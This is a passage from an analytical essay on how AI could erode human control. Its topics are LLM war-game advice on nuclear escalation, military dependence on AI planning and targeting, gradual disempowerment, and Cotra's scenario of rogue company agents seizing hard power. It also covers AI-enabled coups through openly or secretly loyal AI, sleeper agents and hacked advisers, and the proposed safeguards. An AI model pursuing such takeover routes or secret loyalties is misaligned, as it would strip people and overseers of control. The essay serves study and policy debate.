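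The rules explain some of the violence. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down a player's forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect who won. A model that treated this as a game to win had good reason to escalate and little reason to concede. But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because the three models behaved very differently under them.

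Jensen and colleagues tested eight models as advisers. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation, and asked each model to recommend one of a fixed set of options. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear force far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

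This figure is far from Payne's 95%, but the two measure different things. Payne counted a game if either side used a nuclear weapon on any turn, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers to questions, with no score to win. Advice to threaten can also do harm. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves, which included threats.

The recommendations were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models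 recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

An AI adviser that changes its answer when someone repeats the question does not fit Harari's image of a scheming courtier well, because such a courtier would have to pursue one aim for years. The adviser could still contribute to a catastrophe if a leader asked only once and acted on the answer.

Simulated leaders are weak stand-ins for real ones because they have no families in the target cities and no generals who might refuse orders. Payne suggests that they may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions, so their figures can't show whether the models are more warlike than human advisers. An earlier war game about a US-China crisis included national-security experts and found that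 models could be more aggressive than the experts. Neither of the newer studies had a human leader who could say no, so both are better evidence about the advice a leader might receive than about whether the leader would take it.

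## How governments and armed forces come to depend on AI

An AI can gain authority without persuading a leader of anything if the leader's organisation already depends on its work. This can happen through ordinary decisions about staffing and deadlines, none of which looks like giving up power at the time.

Suppose that a military headquarters has forty officers who plan operations. They need four days to write three options, and the commander chooses one. The headquarters then buys an AI that writes ten options in an hour. In this invented example, authority passes in four stages:

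1. The AI drafts the options. The officers check each one against maps, supply figures and their own experience, and they find a few mistakes.
2. The officers stop checking. After a year of good drafts, a thorough check still takes two days and hardly ever finds anything, and the commander wants an answer the same afternoon.
3. Skills and alternatives disappear. Thirty of the officers move to other jobs, and their replacements never learn to write a plan from nothing.
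4. Withdrawal becomes too costly. Someone discovers a consistent flaw in the AI's options, but switching it off would leave the headquarters without plans for months.

The commander keeps the right to choose throughout, but by the end can choose only from the AI's list and can't realistically reject every option on it. This can happen even if the AI is aligned. The headquarters works faster if the AI is reliable, but nobody is in a good position to notice if it isn't.

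The third stage can involve large numbers of people. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help find targets. With twenty people, the corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. An army that reassigned those 2,000 people would have to train replacements before it could do the work the old way again.

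Dependence alone doesn't amount to a permanent loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which people must lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Armies have depended on electricity and oil for generations without ceding authority to either. An AI planner is different because it recommends what to do, so depending on it means depending on its judgement. Even so, a headquarters that could retrain its officers in a year could still recover from this dependence, serious as the problem would be.

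### Why a state might heed people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Paul Christiano anticipated the argument in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", which describes a society that uses AI to pursue whatever it can measure, until people can no longer steer the society towards what they actually want. The 2025 paper named the idea, and by October 2026 it had reached the mainstream news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

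Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't function without human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The paper argues that this second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on human work.

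Most governments get most of their revenue by taxing their citizens, which gives them a reason to invest in schools and the economy. If AI did most of the work, that revenue would come from taxing AI companies' profits, and a government could neglect its citizens without becoming poorer.

A government also needs soldiers and police, who can individually refuse orders. If it badly mistreats the families its soldiers come from, it risks a coup, or an uprising that the army declines to stop. Automated forces would remove both restraints, and better surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grew.

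Finally, laws depend on people to write, interpret and enforce them, and these people use discretion. An official can decide that a rule makes no sense in a particular case. If AI systems took over this work, the law might also become too complicated for citizens to use without their own AI.

The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states become more independent of their citizens, and that rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. This supports the argument only up to a point. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country's institutions at the time the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. Even the richest oil states still need human police, so these cases can't show what would happen to a state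 that didn't.

Governments would have reasons to automate anyway. They would fear falling behind rival states, and AI would be cheaper than civil servants. AI officials would also be easier to control, since they wouldn't build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. This last reason is troubling because human officials' ability to object is part of what makes them a safeguard.

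Relying on AI to govern might have pleasant results at first. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, where people still vote. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Oversight boards still meet, but they need other AI systems to understand what they are overseeing. They call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms or can no longer afford food and land, because AI-run businesses outbid them.

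### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most citizens could lose influence in this way but doubts that everybody would. He can't see why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. He concludes that the most convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power. He guesses that a world where AI is technically aligned and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either of those.

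Defenders of the idea answer that formal power may stop meaning much. The British government still acts in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide what it does. Similarly, an AI that worked for a ministry might serve the ministry's interests while the minister merely signed off on its decisions. The comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because British kings lost their power through violence and the threat of it. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and later monarchs gave up power knowing what could happen if they refused.

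Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. This is a good reason to put off some of the work, but only if someone can see the problem. In the invented headquarters, the officers who could have spotted the flaw have moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues add that the response may also weaken over time, since companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence public opinion and the government that is supposed to regulate them.

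Another objection is that handing over decisions might be a good thing. Human officials can be selfish and incompetent, and Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to give control to an AI that was truly aligned and more capable. Much then depends on how a government would know that an AI met that description. It could risk finding out by trying if it kept the ability to take decisions back, but without that ability it would have to be right the first time.

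In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects instead that such scenarios describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without any real opposition, with feedback loops that only make things worse. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change direction, so he expects serious conflict well before people lose control.

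A dispute in 2026 supports part of this. Anthropic tried to enforce limits on how the US Department of Defense used its AI model, Claude. On 1 May, after the dispute, the department increased the number of AI suppliers allowed on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). As Jedlička would expect, the conflict changed the course of events by making the department less dependent on one company, but it also brought more AI companies into those networks.

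### What American forces did with AI in 2026

The US armed forces are the best-documented case of rapid adoption. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI service, reached 1.5 million users in six months. That is remarkably high for an organisation with a little over two million troops, although civilian staff may account for some of it. But the figure is little evidence of dependence, because someone who once used the service to tidy up an email may count the same as a planner who relies on it every day.

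According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It used Claude through Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies. The pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that information reached senior commanders in minutes, when it used to take hours or days.

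Armed forces are also starting to use AI for the kind of work done in the invented headquarters. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to build courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. In June 2026 the news site Defense One covered a tool that uses AI agents and is intended to give commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). The article notes continuing concerns about the power of agents and how to govern them.

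Policy pushes in the same direction. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, and lets a new board waive many rules on testing, contracts and hiring. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the demand for speed. It also called for reliable and controllable AI but, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, assigned no office or money to ensure this.

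Thirty days is a short time to find out where a new model fails, because its failures can be hard to predict. In METR test results that Nichols cites, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who had seen only the robotics results would probably trust the model with the ten-second task.

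Nichols wants to go further than current practice and openly delegate decisions to AI agents. He thinks commanders should treat agents as subordinates who act on a commander's intent, even when out of contact, while the commander answers for the results. His own experience comes from a hobby, running dozens of agents on computers in his basement to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers get it.

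There are also signs of slow progress. The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not commented on their status. Kane and Chaudhry expect adoption to remain confined to a few enthusiastic offices unless the department invests in training and testing. They also think poor testing could unintentionally limit dependence, because staff who don't know when a model will fail learn not to trust it and work around it.

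Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) finds that most military AI still consists of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Steckler thinks these tools made strikes on Iran faster and more numerous but didn't bring strategic success or change how America fights. On this evidence, American forces are somewhere between the first and second of the four stages, because AI drafts a great deal but it is unclear how thoroughly people check the drafts.

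### Checking a thousand targets a day

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

They might worry because a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If twenty people shared the work without a break, each would have about 29 minutes per target. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven, the programme behind the system, that puts the pace at up to 5,000 targets a day. The same twenty people would then have less than six minutes per target. Central Command may well have used many more people, and planners may have studied some targets for years beforehand, so the figures don't show that anyone skipped a check. But the number of checkers has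 to grow with the number of targets, which removes much of the staff saving that made the AI attractive.

Time also helps a checker only if they have something to check the system's output against. Given half an hour, an analyst may catch a mistake by consulting an independent source of intelligence, but probably won't if they have only the system's own summary.

Experiments have produced mixed results on how readily people defer to machines. Kahn and colleagues tested West Point cadets and members of the public. The cadets rarely accepted an AI's wrong advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. If officers in a headquarters behave the same way, their distrust will sometimes slow the armed forces' growing dependence on AI.

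But questioning the advice was easier for the cadets than it would be for officers using a targeting system. The cadets identified each aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, so they had an opinion to defend. When an AI writes the target list, officers see its answer first and may never form a separate opinion.

The experiment also tested only one of the two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People can act on a machine's wrong advice, as some cadets did, or they can overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have found both in aviation, with older kinds of automation. An officer reviewing targets might reject a bad one that the system had marked as doubtful, but fail to notice that another, marked as a warehouse, was a clinic.

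Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Similarly, the officers in the invented headquarters stopped checking because the system's good record meant that checking was no longer worth the effort. That would have remained true until the system made a serious error.

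According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the design of the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. A headquarters could make analysts record their own assessment before seeing the AI's recommendation. That would bring the job closer to the cadets' experiment, but it would also slow down work that the Pentagon is buying these tools to speed up.

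Human approval can also move to an earlier point in the process, when a commander sets a threshold that the system then applies to many targets. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped select suspected militants in Gaza, suggested that operators had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If a commander accepts targets rated at least 90% likely to be genuine, and the ratings are accurate, up to about 100 of every 1,000 targets will be mistakes even if every operator follows the rules.

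All this evidence is thin for such an important question. Kahn and colleagues describe studies of military users as limited. Cadets identifying aircraft in a classroom exercise are also in a very different situation from generals in a war, or from civil servants, who face no enemy when they use AI to draft regulations.

### Cotra's chain from a company to an army

So far the AI has had no plan. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, is concerned with what happens if an AI that does have one becomes part of a system on which everyone relies. In Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she connects that incident to a possible seizure of power. Her argument has four steps:

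1. An AI company hands over more and more of its work to its own AI agents.
2. A rogue group of agents comes to control the company's operations and the development of its future models.
3. By then, "governments and militaries may fully depend on these systems".
4. The agents use that dependence to seize hard power, meaning control by force.

Cotra explains the third step in another post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI already finds flaws in important software so quickly that developers need AI to repair them in time. Eventually, she argues, every country's military would depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. A country that refused would be defenceless, so this dependence could arise without anyone being lazy or careless.

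Cotra thinks governments and armed forces could end up depending on a single AI supplier. The leading companies are currently within a few months of one another. But if AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability, and no other company's AI could defend anyone against the leader's.

In this chain, the AI has to control the company that makes the next model, but it doesn't have to break into a ministry or win a president's trust. The army installs the model through its normal purchasing procedures, and the 30-day rule would set a deadline for installing it. The chain combines both kinds of route, with a technical takeover inside the company and an institutional one outside it. *AI 2027* describes a similar path, in which Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's own aims.

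The Pentagon has eight AI companies on its classified networks, so it could in principle drop one it no longer trusted. That protects it only if the eight models don't fail together. Cotra expects developers to train AI systems in broadly similar ways, so several might be misaligned at the same time, and she suggests that American and Chinese systems could even cooperate against both governments. Several suppliers are still better than one, because a conspiracy among eight models has more ways to fail.

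She proposes two remedies for a dominant company. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would check that they did both. She is less keen on keeping several companies evenly matched, because a closer race would leave each less time for safety.

The July incident is much stronger evidence for the beginning of this chain than for the end. Cotra writes that it feels more than halfway to a full takeover, compared with the cheating by AIs known six months earlier. But it provides no evidence about whether armies will become unable to function without AI, or what an AI could do with an army that depended on AI to function.

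### Steckler's reply

Jake Steckler, who wrote the Carnegie paper, is a former Army aviation officer who now works at GovAI, an AI governance organisation. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), published on 30 October, quotes Cotra's chain and argues that its last steps are much harder than AI safety writers suppose. Steckler thinks an AI seeking hard power would have to take control of existing weapons, build its own, convince armed forces not to fight back, or do some combination of these.

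Steckler's main argument against the first is that the military has a vast amount of equipment and an AI could reach little of it. The United States has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Its forces operate thousands of aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is under guard, has a human crew and isn't connected to the internet. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

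Even drones still depend largely on people. Most "AI-enabled" drones in use today have human pilots and run on narrow AI, with no general-purpose model. People have to switch on the small ones by hand and load the larger ones onto catapults. Before an AI could seize the arsenal, the military would have to replace much of its equipment with equipment that doesn't yet exist.

Steckler doubts that this will happen quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, three decades after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. He accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but thinks that the need to overcome all of them makes the worst scenarios improbable. (The usual caution about multiplying steps applies here, since an AI needs only one of his three approaches to work.)

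His argument has a different force against each approach:

| How an AI might gain hard power | The main obstacle | How well the obstacle holds |
|---|---|---|
| It takes control of existing weapons | Equipment is offline and needs crews | Very well today, and less well as forces buy weapons that work without crews |
| It builds its own weapons | Factories, parts and time | Well for a secret programme, less well if a government wants the factories |
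| It gets armed forces to stand down | Leaders must give the order and troops must obey it | Offline equipment and slow purchasing make little difference |

Steckler's Carnegie paper adds some detail on the second approach. To make autonomous drones in large numbers, the United States would need to expand manufacturing hugely. It would also need alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives don't yet exist. But Steckler also finds that a total war with a country such as China would lower most, though not all, of the barriers to military AI. The obstacles are therefore weakest in the situation that Cotra and *AI 2027* describe, where each side fears losing to the other's machines. Steckler's argument about obstacles is strongest when applied to a takeover in peacetime within a few years.

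He blocks the move from the first two steps of Cotra's chain to physical force, as long as the dependence in the third step is on weapons that an AI operates. He doesn't block the first two steps themselves, which take place inside an AI company and don't involve tanks.

But armies can also depend on AI for advice and targeting, and his argument covers much less of this. A headquarters can change how it chooses targets without replacing a helicopter fleet. The Carnegie paper acknowledges that AI plays a growing role in decision support, and that software is simpler to build and spread than autonomous drones, although it will also meet institutional resistance and technical limits. In the campaign against Iran, warships and aircraft with human crews could strike targets from an AI-assisted list without any AI controlling a weapon. Human crews are an excellent defence against hacking but a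 poor one against a mistaken order from the proper chain of command, because they have no way of knowing that the target is wrong.

Influence over targets, like influence over a leader, might be enough to cause a single catastrophe but not to gain lasting power over a country. Steckler regards poorly controlled military AI as a large-scale danger that already exists, though one short of takeover. He thinks AI safety advocates should concentrate on it, partly because defence officials are more likely to listen. On this point he is closer to Kulveit and colleagues than his scepticism about takeover suggests.

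He uses the cavalry and the floppy disks to show that armed forces are slow to adopt new technology, but both examples show them being slow to give up old technology. GenAI.mil gained 1.5 million users in six months. If its successors become part of how every headquarters works and then turn out to be untrustworthy, an institution with a history of holding on to old technology will have to remove them.

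## Leaders who use AI to seize or keep power

In Cotra's chain, rogue AI agents exploit an army's dependence on AI for their own ends. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could exploit the same dependence using AI that does exactly what they tell it. How much easier this would make it to seize power depends on what has stopped people before, which is mostly that they needed many others to help them.

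### Why coups succeed or fail

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh closely analysed ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and compiled data on 471 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) similarly reports over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that coups have become less common in recent decades.

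Singh explains a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. Soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed. Choosing the wrong side is also extremely dangerous for them, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

Suppose an officer thinks a coup is wrong. Being on the losing side, which could mean prison or death, would do the officer 100 units of harm, and joining a coup against their conscience would do 20. If the coup's chance of success is *p*, the expected harm is 100(1 − *p*) + 20 from joining and 100*p* from resisting. Joining has the lower expected harm whenever *p* is above 60%.

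An officer may therefore join a coup they dislike because they expect it to win, and if enough officers expect it to win, it will. Plotters therefore try to look as though they have already won. If the officer's moral objection counted for more than 100, they would never join. In mature democracies, most soldiers would find it much harder to act against their conscience and expect other soldiers to feel the same, so even attempts are rare.

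Coup plotters may need more than the army's support. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson points out that plotters can declare a coup and then find that other parts of government and important businesses won't cooperate. Even an established dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson adds that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because an educated, free population gave countries an advantage. He thinks AI could reverse this.

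A would-be ruler who needs people's cooperation has to persuade, pay or frighten a large number of them, and any of them might refuse or tell someone about the plan. This restraint is imperfect, since more than 200 coups have won enough cooperation to succeed.

### Replacing the accomplices

The Forethought report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this need. It assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts in skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that robots can fully replace soldiers.

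The simplest route is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, an army that fears a rival power hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. The head of state argues that robots should obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds reasonable. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. The robots therefore carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused, which could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when the army bought them.

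AI systems can also be secretly loyal to a leader. A chief executive whose staff are mostly AI systems could order them to build this loyalty into the next generation of AI. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until an army bought systems that had it. If people did this work instead, the plot would need many engineers, any of whom could report it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025, however, such deception was basic and easy to discover, and putting it into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult.

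Finally, a few people could have access to far better AI than everyone else. Companies have good reasons not to release AI that is excellent at hacking or designing weapons, but their chief executives could demand unrestricted access, and so could heads of state. If AI also replaced a company's researchers, hardly anyone would know what the company's AI could do. A small group could then use it to hack an army's robots, build weapons secretly or plan a political campaign that its opponents couldn't match.

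| | Human check that it removes | Must the army already use autonomous weapons? | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open loyalty to one leader** | Soldiers and officials who refuse orders or leak them | Yes for a military coup, no for a gradual takeover of government | AI that obeys the law, and no single person in command of too many weapons |
| **Secret loyalty** | Engineers who would have to join the plot, and inspectors who might discover it | Yes for a military coup | Independent audits, strong internal security and several suppliers |
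| **Exclusive access** | Rivals with equally good AI, and staff who would notice misuse | Yes for hacking weapons, no for building them | Sharing AI and information about it with several institutions |

Steckler's objection that an AI could reach only a small part of America's arsenal is weaker when the threat is a coup. As Forethought notes, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when they could stop other forces from intervening. But Singh's account suggests that many of those other forces stayed out because they expected the coup to succeed. Soldiers might be more willing to fight robots that were about to take their jobs, so a few battalions of robots could achieve less than human battalions have.

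In one scenario that doesn't involve robots, most officers in an army rely on the same AI for strategic advice, and a small group of plotters hacks it. The plotters make it tell every officer at the same moment that the coup has broad support and can't be stopped. In the example above, this would raise everyone's estimate of *p* at once, which plotters have always tried to do. This is the most plausible of the report's military scenarios in the near term, because armies are adopting AI advisers much faster than robot soldiers. The plot would be harder to carry out if the army used several AI suppliers, as the Pentagon does, or if officers telephoned one another to check.

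AI that replaced soldiers would also help rulers stay in power. Singh found that coups can start among top officers, in the middle ranks or among ordinary soldiers. An army of machines loyal to the head of state would end coups from below. Generals overthrew many Roman emperors, but a dictator with such an army would no longer have to fear them, and could even replace the allies who helped in the original coup.

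### Safeguards and their limits

Some of Forethought's proposed safeguards are meant to restore leaders' old need for other people's cooperation. Each junior officer might command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would need many officers to cooperate before using a large force. Alternatively, using a large force might require approval from several officials, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

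The report recommends guarding against secret loyalties by giving independent auditors access to a model's internal workings and training data. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review the code. Developers would also record a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training, so that others could later check whether it had been altered. These measures have to work against a company's chief executive, who is the person most likely to insert a secret loyalty.

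To counter the third danger, the report recommends wider access. Strategic advice should usually be available to the public, or at least to legislators from all the main parties. Weapons research is too dangerous to share so widely, so several government bodies should oversee it. The report also advises against merging the leading AI projects into one unless other risks make it necessary. A merger could improve security and ease the race between companies, but it would leave nobody outside the project with the expertise to check its AI.

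Training AI to obey the law is complicated because a coup may begin with a dispute about what the law is. An AI that deferred completely to a supreme court would let the court stage a coup. If it followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people would have too much power. If it relied on its own judgement, it might accept a loophole nobody had thought of. Davidson and his co-authors have no full solution, but recommend testing AI on a huge range of strange and controversial cases.

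Letting robots refuse a president's orders is also in tension with ordinary AI safety. Refusal is a safeguard if the robot is right, but a loss of control if it is misaligned. An off-switch helps against misaligned robots, but it also lets the president disable robots that were right to refuse.

A leader may also remove the safeguards. According to the report, some are hard for a leader to remove alone, since a government can't rewrite an AI company's terms of service on its own. But the government can look for other suppliers, as the US Department of Defense did after its dispute with Anthropic. This weakened one safeguard, a supplier's power to set limits, but strengthened another, the use of several suppliers. A better reply is that many leaders are opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years removing safeguards first.

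*AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post announcing the report of the same name, drew a more cynical objection. One commenter suggested that leaders who took the danger seriously might put their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that any coup would be by their own side.

### A president with an opinion on everything

Leaders can also gain power without a coup. *The Legal Path to Autocracy* (Pousadela, 2026) describes presidents in several African countries and elsewhere who use constitutional amendments, courts and parliaments to stay in office beyond the original limits. Voters can still remove such leaders, and after Viktor Orbán's election defeat in Hungary in 2026, *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) pointed out that this isn't uncommon. But an election can remove a leader only if officials count the votes honestly, and the Forethought report warns especially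 about loyal AI systems replacing people in bodies such as electoral commissions.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the US Department of Justice, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that even existing AI could greatly strengthen an American president. He starts from unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does, because the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. The Supreme Court has increasingly accepted this view.

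In practice, no president could exercise such control over nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein estimates that even a president who loves policy detail has time for only 20 or 30 major issues. Civil servants decide the rest. They may not know what the president wants, and they can delay instructions or interpret them narrowly.

An AI trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could predict what the president would think about a wetlands permit or a label for organic food. Agencies could then check every memo and recommendation against the AI's predictions, and the president would occasionally review a sample of decisions to keep the AI accurate. Rozenshtein cites an early sign of this from 2025, when the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation.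 That use was far more limited, but he points out that the same technology could search all employees' messages for dissent.

He describes four other ways in which AI could add to presidential power:

- **Emergencies:** AI-enabled attacks could create a constant sense of crisis, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies.
- **Enforcement:** AI could detect every minor offence. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would pursue only the serious cases.
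- **Public messages:** the government could flood social media with personalised messages, and existing free-speech law doesn't limit how much it says.
- **Secrecy:** Congress and the courts can't easily check decisions that are classified, made in seconds and impossible to explain.

Some of this would improve government. Rozenshtein accepts that AI could speed up services and treat similar offences more consistently. Friction in the civil service also obstructs elected presidents trying to do lawful things voters asked for. His case is strongest where the friction protects something specific, such as an official's freedom to refuse an unlawful order, and weakest where it just means nothing gets done.

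One of his own examples also complicates the idea that AI concentrates power in the president. An American military AI detects a foreign intrusion and disables the attacker's air defences within three minutes. The president hears about it afterwards, over breakfast. In this case the executive branch gains power at the expense of Congress, but the president loses power too.

Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require the government to get its approval before deploying very capable AI, limit emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them, and create an independent inspector general for AI. He is less confident about these remedies than about the problem. A president could veto the laws or interpret them narrowly, and could keep the AI systems classified.

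Extreme concentration of power may not require a coup or a determined president. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar argued that it could also happen through more gradual changes. The interventions she favours include AI tools that help people understand what is happening, and giving several branches of government access to the best AI.

### What the 23% estimate means

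In November 2026 Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, in which a writer using the name nonplus gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that probability comes from routes involving a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could see the threat and has the means to stop it.

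The ranking makes sense if seizing or keeping power this way requires both authority and capable AI. An autocrat already has the authority and needs only the AI. The head of a democratic government and the head of an AI company each have what the other lacks. A company acting alone would have to build power in secret or persuade the government not to interfere.

The numbers are much less reliable. They combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The estimate also assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that someone has solved the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

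These assumptions make it a mistake to compare the 23% directly with someone's estimate of the chance of AI takeover. Suppose superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving this century. Suppose also that AI takes over in half of the cases where alignment remains unsolved, and never otherwise. The comparison then depends heavily on how likely people are to solve alignment. (The middle column leaves out any human seizure of power in a world where alignment fails.)

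| Chance of solving alignment, if superintelligence arrives | Overall chance that fewer than 25 people control the future | Overall chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.7% | 14% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 3.5% |

The 23% is the same in both rows, but AI takeover is the larger risk in the first and the smaller in the second. People who agree about politics may therefore still disagree about which danger deserves more attention, because they disagree about alignment.

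*What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an earlier Cognitive Revolution episode with Davidson, puts the likelihood of AI-enabled coups at about 10% over the next 30 years. This lower figure doesn't show that the danger has since doubled, because it covers a shorter period and a different event. A coup could succeed in one country without giving anyone control of humanity's future, and an autocracy could gain that control without a coup.

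### Is a human seizure of power a loss of control?

Under the strict definition, a leader's use of AI to seize or keep power isn't loss of control, because somebody still controls the AI. A perfectly aligned AI would be no protection against a leader it faithfully obeyed, so solving alignment would still leave this problem open. Calling both problems loss of control could hide that.

Whether people or an AI took power, people outside the ruling group would lose their ability to direct or stop the AI. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about 80,000 Hours' work on concentrated power, includes two objections in its footnotes to separating human takeovers from AI takeovers. The first is that most takeovers would probably involve both people and AI seeking power, so it would be hard to tell at the time which kind was happening. The second is that most of the value of the future would be lost either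 way, even if it later became clear who was in charge.

The second complaint is open to dispute. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* considered a case in which a human takeover destroys a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it. A human dictator who prevented an AI takeover might then be the better outcome if the chance of one were otherwise over 10%. If that chance were 20%, for example, the expected loss would be 20% without the dictator and 10% with one.

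This works only if the dictator prevents an AI takeover. Someone who replied to the commenter thought that a person who used AI to stage a coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power. Suppose the same 20% of AIs are misaligned and take over regardless. The expected loss after a coup is then 28%, with 20% from those cases and 8% from the rest, where a human dictator stays in charge. That is worse than having no coup. The value of separating human takeover from AI takeover therefore depends on whether a human takeover makes an AI takeover less likely.

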